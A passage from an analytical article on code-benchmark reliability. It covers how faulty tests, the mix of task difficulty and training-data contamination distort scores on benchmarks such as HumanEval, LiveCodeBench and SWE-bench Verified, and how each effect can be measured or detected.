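Some of those fixes may be wrong, since loosening any test lets more programs through. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed fixes there then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers read a sample from each, and in four of the five, the fixes solved the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of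 correct fixes, though the gap between 61% and 29% suggests that many of the rejections were unfair.

Dan and colleagues instead repaired the instructions and left the tests almost entirely unchanged. In one task, the tests required a program to report an application as `Sample`, but the instructions led two of four model setups to report `Sample.app`. The repaired instructions state that the program should remove the suffix. When the researchers made this kind of repair to a task their audits had flagged, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve the new version from the text alone. The researchers discarded a task if stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

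Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. This score is consistent with faulty tasks having caused many of the earlier failures, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the revision removed 89 tasks and clearer instructions can also make a task easier.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) looks for the smallest useful addition. It gave models the names that the tests and the solution share, their file locations and the inputs each function takes. On 68 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 38 with no hints, 37 with the names alone and 50 with the locations and inputs added. With longer hints that also described what the code should do, it solved 39, and the reason for such a large drop is unclear. Each setup had only one run per task, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the other two models in the study also improved when given names, locations and inputs.

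Adding tests to catch wrong programs can create new unstated requirements. *TestJack* (2026) generated extra tests for DeepSWE, another repository-level benchmark. In 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, these tests relied on at least one requirement that wasn't in the prompt and that most of the successful models didn't meet. A benchmark that adopted those tests without clarifying the prompts would reject programs that meet all the stated requirements.

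### Both errors in one score

A suite can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones at the same time. Let p be the share of a model's programs that are correct, r the share of correct programs that fail, and a the share of wrong programs that pass. Then

measured score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The first term is the share of programs that are correct and pass, and the second is the share that are wrong and pass. With p = 0.5, r = 0.05 and a = 0.2, the score is 0.475 + 0.1 = 0.575. This is 7.5 percentage points above p, even though the suite rejects some correct programs. The table keeps the same r and a and varies p.

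| True rate | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 35.0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 4.0% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 2.0% | 87.5% |

False accepts and false rejects cancel out when p, the share of programs that are correct, equals a/(a + r), where a is the share of incorrect programs that pass and r is the share of correct programs that fail. That value is 80% here. The score is too high when p is below it and too low when p is above it. False rejects therefore matter more as models improve, because a strong model writes many correct programs that the tests can wrongly reject.

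The formula can also be written as a + p(1 − r − a), so the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − a. With the rates above, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7.5 points.

Tests written by models can be much worse than that, even when they catch most wrong fixes. In *SWEPatchTest* (2026), the tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the most wrong fixes (88.57%) but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones, so a is about 0.11 and r about 0.50. With those rates, two models with true scores of 80% and 50% would get measured scores of about 42% and 31%.

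Allowing several attempts per task reduces the effect of false rejects but gives wrong programs more chances to pass. Suppose half of a model's correct programs happen to use the name that a test requires. If the model writes five correct programs independently, the chance that all five fail is only 1 in 32, so most of these false rejects don't affect pass@5. If no correct program can pass a task's tests, the task stays unsolved however many attempts the model gets, unless a wrong program passes.

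### When faulty tests change the ranking

If r and a are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, a higher true rate gives a higher score, so the ranking stays the same apart from chance. The ranking can change when r or a differs between models. In the example below, the suite accepts 20% of each model's wrong programs but rejects a larger share of model A's correct ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
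|---|---|---|
| True rate | 70% | 65% |
| Correct programs rejected | 15% | 2% |
| Measured score | 65.5% | 70.7% |

Model B might write code more like the original developers' code, or its training data might have included their fix. Either would help it meet requirements that the task doesn't state.

The rates seem to differ in practice. If every fix that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, the 30 leading submissions to SWE-bench Verified would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of them would change rank, by up to ten places. False accepts can also reorder the leaderboard. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes (19.78%) that the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

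Counting changes of rank somewhat exaggerates the effect, because each task is worth only 0.2 points on this benchmark and neighboring submissions can differ by only a few tasks. At a score of 80%, the standard error from the choice of 500 tasks is about 1.8 points, so some of those ranks were uncertain before anyone changed the tests.

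## How task difficulty shapes the score

Even if every test were perfect, a benchmark score would still depend on how many of the tasks are hard. Researchers measure difficulty by a task's label, a rating computed from human contest results, or the share of models that fail the task, and these measures often disagree.

### Labels, ratings and failure rates

LeetCode labels each problem easy, medium or hard, but such labels don't follow a common scale. Codeforces gives its problems numerical ratings instead, and researchers who convert these ratings into labels use very different cutoffs.

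| Source | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 800 | above 800, up to 1000 | above 1000, up to 1300 |
| Jha and Jha | 800–1400 | 1401–1900 | 1901–3500 |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro* | up to 2000 | above 2000, up to 3000 | above 3000 |

Every Codeforces problem that Jain and colleagues label hard would be easy under both of the other schemes.

Codeforces computes these ratings from contest results. It rates contestants with Elo, a system best known from chess, and after a contest it places each problem on the same scale. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. More generally, a solver rated r solves a problem rated d with probability

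1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

When a solver rated 2000 attempts a problem rated 2400, the exponent is 1, so the chance of success is 1/11, or about 9%. The chance falls to 1% on a problem rated 2800 and rises to 91% on one rated 1600.

Measuring difficulty by the share of models that fail a task requires no human data, but the result depends on which models the researchers test. It also makes a task with a faulty test or a vague description look hard, as Sharifloo and colleagues found in BigCodeBench-Hard. Of their six models, Llama-3.3-70B failed the most HumanEval tasks but the fewest BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. One BigCodeBench-Hard task, which most programmers wouldn't call hard, required the program to go through the addresses in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 failed because it left out two addresses that are reserved by convention, while Llama passed because it included every address,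 as the task literally asked.

### The same model on a different mix of tasks

In the 2023 study of ChatGPT on LeetCode, Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues reported pass@1 separately for each label.

| LeetCode's label | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.890 | 0.860 |
| Medium | 0.674 | 0.710 |
| Hard | 0.400 | 0.468 |
| All 2,033 tasks | 0.664 | 0.691 |

The overall figure is an average of the three rates, weighted by the number of tasks with each label. Suppose the Python rates stay fixed and only the mix changes. With 50% easy, 40% medium and 10% hard tasks, the score is

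0.5 × 0.890 + 0.4 × 0.674 + 0.1 × 0.400 = 0.755

ChatGPT's score is 0.559 when 10% of the tasks are easy, 40% are medium and 50% are hard. The score falls by almost 20 percentage points because the mix of tasks changes, although ChatGPT is no worse at any level of difficulty.

The mix of easy and harder tasks can also affect which of two scores is higher. ChatGPT did better in Java than in Python on medium and hard tasks, but better in Python on easy ones.

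| Easy / medium / hard | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| 10 / 40 / 50 | 55.9% | 60.4% |

Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the languages, so the table is weak evidence about Java. But the same arithmetic applies when comparing two models. A model that is better in every tier will lead on any mix of tiers that both models share, but it can still get the lower headline score if its developer tested it on a harder set of tasks. Headline scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same tasks. Otherwise, it is safer to compare the models tier by tier.

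A model's overall score on LiveCodeBench depends on how the difficulty tiers are weighted. Jain and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 88.3% of easy tasks, 33.2% of medium tasks and 4.2% of hard tasks. Their total of 41.9% is the plain average of these three rates. Counting every task equally would raise it to about 46%, because the hard tier has the fewest tasks.

The share of hard tasks also differs between releases. It was 24% in the 511 tasks that Jain and colleagues used for code generation. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), a study of hidden reasoning in language models, counts 80 hard problems in the part that release 6 added. Sharifloo and colleagues put the size of that part at 175 problems, which makes 46% of it hard. If GPT-4o kept the same success rate in each tier, and the other tasks split between easy and medium as before, its score would fall from about 46% to 34%. (Anyone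 comparing old tasks with new ones has to rule out this effect, along with changes in difficulty within a tier.)

### Floors and ceilings

A task that every model solves or every model fails doesn't help rank the models, because it affects all their scores equally. A benchmark has a ceiling problem when it has too many tasks that every model solves, and a floor problem when it has too many that every model fails.

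The results of Sharifloo and colleagues show how many tasks in each benchmark distinguished between their six models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by all six | Solved by none | Solved by some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 1 | 50 (30%) |
| MBPP (subset) | 378 | 318 | 2 | 58 (15%) |
| LiveCodeBench (January–April 2025) | 175 | 43 | 35 | 97 (55%) |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 14 | 76 | 58 (39%) |

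MBPP has more than twice as many tasks as LiveCodeBench here, but far fewer that distinguish between the models, so its size makes its results look more precise than they are.

Removing the uninformative tasks would make the gaps between models look bigger without adding evidence. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 31 more tasks than GPT-4o. That same difference is a lead of 18 percentage points on all 175 tasks and 32 points on the 97 that some models solved.

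Jain and colleagues excluded problems above a certain difficulty from LiveCodeBench because nearly every model would have scored close to zero on them, and differences of less than one percentage point would have decided the ranking. When they designed the benchmark, GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. The AtCoder problems come only from beginner contests, with the hardest ones left out, and the nine Codeforces problems all come from the site's two easiest divisions.

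Many models scored at or near zero in the hard tier. The versions of Gemma-2b and DeepSeek Coder 33B without instruction training both scored zero there, although they solved 6.1% and 39.4% of the easy tasks. The best hard-tier score was 5.1%, by a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The ranking of 2024 models therefore depended almost entirely on the easy and medium tiers.

Leaving out the hardest problems made sense, but it raised the average. Adding a fourth, equally weighted tier that every model failed would have lowered GPT-4o's total from 41.9% to 31.4% without changing the ranking. A LiveCodeBench score is thus a success rate on contest problems that Jain and colleagues thought the models of the time had some chance of solving, rather than on contest problems in general.

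### LiveCodeBench Pro

*LiveCodeBench Pro* excludes LeetCode problems as too easy and too likely to be in training data. It draws its 584 problems from Codeforces, ICPC and olympiad contests up to April 2025. According to the paper, a world-class contestant can usually solve an easy problem in about 15 minutes. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard ones.

The table lists some of the first results, from 2025.

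| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

None of the 20 models solved a hard problem. Ten attempts per problem raised the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334, but its score on hard problems stayed at zero.

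These zeros add little to what the ratings already imply. By the Elo formula, a solver rated 2116 has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and a lower chance on anything harder. A human contestant with that rating would probably have scored zero as well. The paper presents the zeros as evidence of a large gap between models and the best humans, and that gap was real at the time.

#### How a model gets a rating

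To rate a model, the researchers treat it as a contestant. They find the rating r that best fits its passes and failures on the Codeforces problems, using the Elo formula and a prior assumption about which ratings are plausible. This corrects for an uneven mix of tasks, as two results for o4-mini-high show.

| Type of problem | Average problem rating | pass@1 | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pointers | 1777 | 75% | 1923 |
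| Segment tree | 2629 | 37% | 2495 |

Two-pointer solutions move two positions through a list. A segment tree is a data structure for quickly answering questions about parts of a list. The model's pass rate is much higher on two-pointer problems, but mainly because they are far easier, and solving 37% of the segment-tree problems, rated around 2600, is the greater achievement. Solving the Elo formula for the model's rating, r, at each group's average difficulty gives about 1970 for two-pointer problems and 2540 for segment-tree problems, close to the published ratings.

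The paper also states that, at equal pass rates, a model that solves harder problems gets the higher rating, but this is true only if the models attempted different problems. The best-fitting r is the one at which the expected number of solved problems matches the actual number, apart from the adjustment for the prior. Two models that attempt the same problems and solve equally many will therefore get the same rating, even if one solved harder problems. On a shared set of tasks, Elo ranks models exactly as pass@1 does. Elo is useful for comparing results from different sets, or models with people.

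### Where models and people disagree

Difficulty ratings based on human performance don't fully capture what is hard for a model. If they did, a model would get about the same rating from every type of contest, because the formula accounts for differences in problem difficulty. But in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, ten models had an average rating of 1422 on problems from Division 4, the easiest Codeforces contests, and 1111 on problems from contests open to contestants of all levels. Something about the problems in the open contests must therefore be harder for models than for people.

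The researchers think models do worse on problems that need an original idea. A team of olympiad medalists tagged each problem by topic, and the researchers sorted the topics into those that mainly require knowledge of a standard technique, those that require careful step-by-step derivation, and those that depend on an observation that makes the solution short. Models did well on the first two groups. On several topics in the third, including game theory and greedy algorithms (which take the best-looking option at each step), most models had ratings below 1500. Human contestants' performance varied less by topic.

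The proposed explanation is that standard techniques appear many times in the training data, whereas a new observation doesn't. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Consistent with this explanation, three of the five topics where o4-mini gained most from ten attempts were game theory, greedy algorithms and problems with many separate cases. The researchers suggest that a model can sometimes guess the key observation without proving it, and more attempts allow more guesses.

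The medalists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by human contestants of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the contestants' programs, and 25 fewer in the implementation.

#### Algorithm type and rating in 2026

The June 2026 study by Jha and Jha seems well suited to separating algorithm type from difficulty, because its 315 Codeforces problems include 15 for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty tiers. The figures below come from the runs with a plan and a proof.

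| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9% | 39.0% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.4% | 70.5% | 28.6% |

Algorithm type made much less difference. Claude's pass rates ranged from 60.0% on dynamic programming (building a solution from solutions to smaller subproblems) and binary search to 68.9% on data structures. GPT-4o's ranged from 28.9% on greedy problems to 42.2% on data structures and implementation. Each type has only 45 problems, which gives each rate a standard error of about 7 points, so even the largest gaps could be due to chance.

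The individual combinations are even less reliable, since one problem is worth 6.7 points. When Jha and Jha asked for code alone, GPT-4o beat Claude on hard mathematics by 27% to 13%, or four problems to two. When they also asked for a plan and a proof, Claude led by 20% to 13%, or three problems to two. They interpret the reversal as a sign that GPT-4o relies on brute-force computation more than on derivation, but they advise caution about differences this small.

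Jha and Jha also describe dynamic programming as a universal weakness at high difficulty, because GPT-4o solved none of the 15 hard problems and Claude solved three. But in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, dynamic programming was one of o4-mini-high's best topics. The two studies tested different models and also treated difficulty differently. Jha and Jha's hard tier runs from 1901 to 3500. A solver rated 2000 would have a 64% chance of solving a problem at the bottom of that range and about one chance in 5,600 at the top. If the dynamic programming problems were nearer the top, they would have lower pass rates for that reason alone. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, dynamic programming problems had an average rating of 2431, compared with 1708 for greedy problems.

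The main limitation of Jha and Jha's study is that all its problems predate both models' training cutoffs, so the results mix recall with problem solving. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the problems' age makes failures more telling. That is fair, but passes are harder to interpret, particularly on hard tasks, where scores in other studies fall most for problems published after the cutoff.

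#### Longer programs fail more often

Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues found that 87.2% of ChatGPT's Python programs with fewer than ten lines passed, compared with 26.5% of those with more than 50. In Java, the pass rate fell from 83.8% for programs of 10 to 20 lines to 47.8% for those with more than 50. They suggest that longer programs are harder to get right because more parts can interact.

That may be part of the reason, but harder problems also tend to need longer programs, and a model that misses the neat solution may write a long one instead. A fairer test would compare long and short programs for tasks of equal difficulty, but the published rates combine all three labels, so they don't show that asking for shorter code would help.

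Sharifloo and colleagues avoided one of these problems by measuring the reference solutions, whose length doesn't depend on what a model writes. On LiveCodeBench, more models failed tasks with longer and more complex solutions, but no single measure accounted for more than 32% of the variation. On HumanEval and MBPP there was practically no relationship. BigCodeBench-Hard's solutions are about half as long as LiveCodeBench's, but all six models failed half of its tasks, compared with a fifth of LiveCodeBench's.

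### Which tasks still separate current models

LiveCodeBench is now too easy to distinguish the best models. On the *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard (2026) maintained by Vals AI, a company that tests models, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on September 1, 2026, with 90.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.5%. With slightly more than 1,000 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is too large to rank these three models reliably. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

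According to Vals AI, models are nearly perfect on the easy tasks, do well on medium ones and struggle with hard ones. "Struggle" is too strong for the leaders. If a quarter of the tasks are hard, as in the earlier release, a model with 90.5% overall must solve at least 60% of the hard tasks, even if it fails nowhere else. With 46% hard tasks, the minimum would be 79%. The hard tier is still where the best models have most room to differ. (It is also where weak tests are most likely to inflate a score.)

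The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives the smaller model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B a score of 18.9% on LiveCodeBench's release 6, so the easy and medium tasks remain useful for testing models of that size.

The same report lists Gemini 3 Pro at 91.7%, while Vals AI gives it 86.4%. That score ranks it 23rd on Vals AI's leaderboard, where 91.7% would rank first. Different task sets may explain part of the gap. "LiveCodeBench v6" can mean the 175 problems that Sharifloo and colleagues used, the 454 in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, or the full collection of more than 1,000. Codesota warns that the rows on its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard (2026) may cover different periods. The highest score on LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard is 93.5%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, while Vals AI measured about 87.5% for two DeepSeek V4 models. The settings may differ as well as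 the tasks.

LiveCodeBench Pro leaves the strongest models more room to improve, though little on its easy problems. Wizwand's *competitive programming* page lists best scores of 96.6% and 94.8% on the easy problems from the first two quarters of 2025. On Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2887, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and GPT-5 at 2176. Small differences between such lists aren't meaningful, since Codesota's ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 are more than 200 points below those in the original paper.

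By the Elo formula, a model rated 2887 has a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and a 3% chance of solving one rated 3500. Models at that level should therefore solve some of the hard-tier problems on which every model scored zero in 2025, and stronger models have come out since. The hard tier and the upper part of the medium tier are the most informative for these models, while the easy tier can still rank much weaker ones.

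## How test problems get into training data, and how this is detected

A model may pass a hard task because it trained on the solution. That pass raises the score like any other, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new task of the same difficulty. Contamination takes several forms, which the bank puzzle from HumanEval can illustrate.

| Training data contains | Example for the bank puzzle | What the model could gain |
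|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the task | The function's opening line and docstring, word for word | Familiarity with the task, but no answer |
| A near copy | The same puzzle about points in a game, with a new function name | The method, if a solution comes with it |
| The solution | The loop that adds up the operations | A program that passes |
| The hidden tests | The six lists and their required answers | Answers to look up, or requirements that the task doesn't state |
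| Practice material | Hundreds of other puzzles about running totals | Real skill, at least on puzzles of this style |

The last row isn't contamination, because the training data contains none of the test material. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) use "benchmaxxing" for aiming such practice at a particular benchmark, for example by generating similar tasks or tuning the model to the expected answer format. They call training on the test material itself "benchleaking". The two can overlap in practice. If a developer has a model generate thousands of practice puzzles, one of them may be the bank puzzle in a new setting, particularly if HumanEval was in that model's own training data.

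### Routes into the training data

HumanEval's tasks, solutions and tests are in one public file, which anyone can copy into another repository. Contest problems spread similarly because contestants post their solutions. Jain and colleagues report that the StarCoder models were trained on contest problems, and they consider APPS already contaminated. The tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 open-source Python projects whose developers published the fixes long ago, so later copies of those projects contain the answers. OpenAI points out that the release notes describing the changes are also public.

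After initial training on general text and code, developers train models further on datasets of example tasks with answers. Many of these datasets recombine older ones, and some contain benchmarks. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, traced where popular datasets came from. AI agents read each dataset's description and any linked papers, blogs and code repositories, listed its sources, and then repeated the process for each source. People checked the agents' uncertain links. Starting from 30 highly ranked code datasets, the search produced a network of 371 datasets with 882 links between them.

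Much of the code material came from programming contests, including problems, solutions and test cases. The search also found benchmarks used as training data. The DeepCoder-Preview training set includes LiveCodeBench-v5, and a mathematics set called Big-Math-RL-Verified draws on the benchmark Omni-MATH. Other developers build on such sets because of their good reputation, and may not know they are inheriting test problems. *OpenDataArena* itself uses LiveCodeBench-v5 and Omni-MATH to rank training sets, so its own leaderboard could rank sets higher because they contain the test problems.

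LiveCodeBench's problems are dated, so a developer can legitimately train a model on the older ones and test it on the newer ones. Testing that model on the whole collection, however, would include problems it was trained on. The tracing method relies on documentation, so it can't find a benchmark that nobody mentioned.

### Searching the training data for overlaps

A developer can look for leaks by searching the training data for the benchmark's text. One common method splits each task description into overlapping runs of a fixed number of words and searches for each one. The 11-word sentence "It must return True if the balance ever drops below zero" contains four runs of eight words. If these turn up in a training document, the developer can delete the document or leave the task out of the score.

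This search misses reworded problems. For example, "Report whether the account was ever overdrawn" describes the same task as the original but shares no eight-word run with it. Looser methods count the edits needed to turn one text into the other, or compare programs by their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code. Comparing syntax trees can reveal a copy even if someone has renamed all the variables.

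When a program is short, a matching solution is weak evidence of copying, because two programmers who have never seen HumanEval could easily write the same loop for its bank puzzle. A matching docstring is much stronger evidence, because nobody would come up with the same wording and examples independently.

OpenAI recommends that publishers protect benchmark files with passwords, and that developers strictly filter their training data for canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that publishers put in benchmark files so that developers can find those files and remove them. It works only if copies retain it, and someone who pastes a single task into a forum post is unlikely to include it.

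All these searches require the training data, which most developers don't release. Without it, researchers have to infer contamination from the model's behavior.

### Clues in the model's probabilities

Some methods use the probability that a model assigns to each token of a text. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) measures the average log probability of a benchmark item, then measures it again with another item from the same benchmark placed before it. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item usually raises the probability by showing what the items look like. If the model has memorized the benchmark, the extra item adds little and can lower the probability by disrupting the model's recall. The contamination score is the share of items whose probability falls. If the probability fell for 41 of HumanEval's 164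 tasks, the score would be 25%.

The researchers tested this on 13 models with published training data. When they compared a dataset the model had trained on with one it hadn't, the first had the higher score 99.9% of the time. For the best of three older methods, the figure was 89.6%.

That result is not decisive, because the two groups of datasets also contained different kinds of text. The unseen group included recent news and benchmarks published after the models' cutoffs. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its score rose sharply even on MMLU questions it had not seen. The method evidently can't distinguish training on the test items from training on similar ones.

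Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove a benchmark was in the training data. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and advise comparing several models on the same benchmark, since an unseen dataset can score as high as 60%. The method requires token probabilities, so it can't be used on commercial models whose developers withhold them.

### Recitation tests

A recitation test checks whether a model can write out test material that is not in its prompt. Some earlier tests supplied the first half of a question and checked whether the model could complete it. A correct completion is hard to interpret, because the first half may make much of the second easy to guess. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving all of the text they are looking for out of the prompt.

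They tested four base models, which are models without the further training that turns them into assistants. If a base model receives a few solved tasks followed by an unsolved one, it normally writes a solution and then continues with another task in the same format. Harnesses usually cut off these additional tasks. The researchers instead let the models write until they reached a limit (1,024 tokens for HumanEval) and compared the additional tasks with the rest of the test set. For each HumanEval task, they supplied three solved examples and collected four continuations.

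For HumanEval, a continuation counts as a match only if it contains a task's complete opening line and docstring, followed by its complete reference solution. Only capitalization and spacing may differ. A different program doesn't count, even if it would pass the tests.

In one run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, was given task 66, solved it, and then wrote out tasks 67 to 70 in order, with their descriptions and reference solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from task 67. The order suggests that the model had trained on a copy of the dataset and not just on scattered solutions, but it doesn't show whether Baidu included the copy deliberately.

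| Base model | HumanEval, description only | HumanEval, with solution | HumanEval+, description only | HumanEval+, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 98.2% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 6.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 78.0% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0% | 9.1% | 23.2% | 2.4% |
| Hy3-preview | 18.9% | 6.7% | 17.7% | 2.4% |

Each figure is the share of a benchmark's 164 tasks that the model recited. Under the strict rule, ERNIE recited 158 HumanEval tasks. The two models at the bottom of the table recited far fewer, but DeepSeek still recited 15 tasks with their solutions and Hy3 recited 11.

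On HumanEval+, the strict rule detects almost no contamination in ERNIE, although the model reproduced nearly every description. The rule requires a match with HumanEval+'s rewritten reference solutions, and ERNIE had probably memorized the originals. In such cases, the description-only figure measures contamination better.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model never trained on the tasks. Qin and colleagues note that even a rate of zero means only that their test found no contamination. A model may have trained on a task without being able to recite it, or might recite it only after a different prompt.

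A model can occasionally match a benchmark's text even if it hasn't leaked. One of the 20 benchmarks in the study, WinoGrande, consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can guess the other. All four models matched 12% to 15% of it, and the researchers disregard those results. HumanEval tasks aren't paired this way, and guessing a long docstring along with its typo is practically impossible.

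### Marking leaked tasks wrong

Qin and colleagues also calculate an adjusted score, the Anti-Hack score, by taking an ordinary benchmark run and counting every recited task as wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, because it recited all but six of the 164 tasks.

The adjusted score assumes that without the leak, the model would have failed every recited task. It would surely have solved some of them, so the adjusted score is a lower bound on what the model would have scored if trained on clean data. This holds only if the test found every leak, since a leaked task that the model didn't recite still earns credit. The adjusted score isn't an estimate of skill, because marking 158 tasks wrong limits it to 3.66% however capable the model is.

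The last column below shows the score with the recited tasks left out altogether, calculated by dividing the adjusted score by the share of tasks that the model didn't recite. These figures are approximate because the published scores are the best of several prompt formats.

| Base model | HumanEval score | Adjusted score | Score on tasks not recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
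| MiMo-V2.5 | 98.8% | 25.8% | about 98% |
| Hy3-preview | 88.7% | 82.6% | about 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4% | 67.8% | about 75% |

By this calculation, the leaks seem to have made almost no difference, which is just as misleading. If ERNIE trained on a file containing all 164 tasks, it had seen the remaining six too. Neither calculation can give a clean model's score when almost the whole benchmark has leaked.

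The adjusted score also depends heavily on the matching rule. On HumanEval+, ERNIE's score falls from 84.8% to 78.7% under the strict rule, but to 1.2% if reproducing the problem description is enough to count as a match.

After the adjustment, ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek and Hy3 lose less than 1.5 points each. This shows that ERNIE's lead depends on tasks it could recite. It doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest model, because the adjustment gives it no credit for leaked tasks it might have solved anyway.

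### OpenAI's probes of SWE-bench Verified

Assistant models don't just continue a list of tasks, so testers have to question them to find out what they can recite. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given each task's description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns per task to get each model to reveal them, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

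For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. In the clearest published example, Gemini received only a task's identifier and reproduced the main point of a bug report about usernames that end in a line break. It also wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers.

The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI makes them sound. In one, GPT-5.2 received part of a description about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It answered with a check for a missing username or password. The hint didn't mention the password, but the original fix checks for it too. OpenAI calls GPT-5.2's answer the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the check a few lines too early, before the function looks for the username under a different label, so it would reject users whose name arrives that way.

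Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, almost perfectly. The fix deleted those lines from the public source code, but a model working on the task receives the code as it was before the fix. Claude's answer therefore shows that it had memorized part of Astropy, but not necessarily anything that would help it pass.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. The same procedure found much less contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. This makes it less likely that GPT-5's questioning alone produced the results on SWE-bench Verified.

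### How leaks and faulty tests compound

Leaked information is especially useful when the tests check something the task doesn't mention. In one SWE-bench Verified task, based on the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI attributes this to Django's release notes, which list the parameter under version 4.1. A model can therefore learn a missing requirement from ordinary documentation written after the fix, without having seen a copy of the benchmark.

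A made-up benchmark of 100 tasks shows how contamination interacts with tests that enforce unstated requirements. In 80 tasks the description is complete, and in the other 20 the tests enforce a requirement that the description leaves out. A model that has seen none of the answers solves 80% of the first group and guesses the missing requirement in 10% of the second. A second model has the same ability but has seen the answers to half the tasks in each group, and it passes every task whose answer it has seen.

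| | Clean model | Contaminated model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on 80 sound tasks | 64 | 72 |
| Passes on 20 tasks with an unstated requirement | 2 | 11 |
| Score | 66% | 83% |

More than half of the 17-point gain comes from the 20 faulty tasks. If both models could solve 95% of the sound tasks without help, the leak would add only two passes on those tasks, but still nine on the faulty ones. Near the top of a leaderboard, exposure to the answers can therefore matter more than an improvement in ability. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but gives no figures. It concludes that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

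Weak tests can let a model score well by reciting incorrect solutions. HumanEval's tests accept all of its own reference solutions, including the 18 that EvalPlus found to be defective, so a model that recited every solution would score 100%. On HumanEval+, it would fail wherever the added tests exposed a defect. ERNIE's scores of 100% on HumanEval and 84.8% on HumanEval+ partly fit this pattern, but the 18 defects can explain at most 11 points of the difference. GPT-4 scored 12 points lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, with no comparable evidence of recitation.

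#### Models that know the hidden tests

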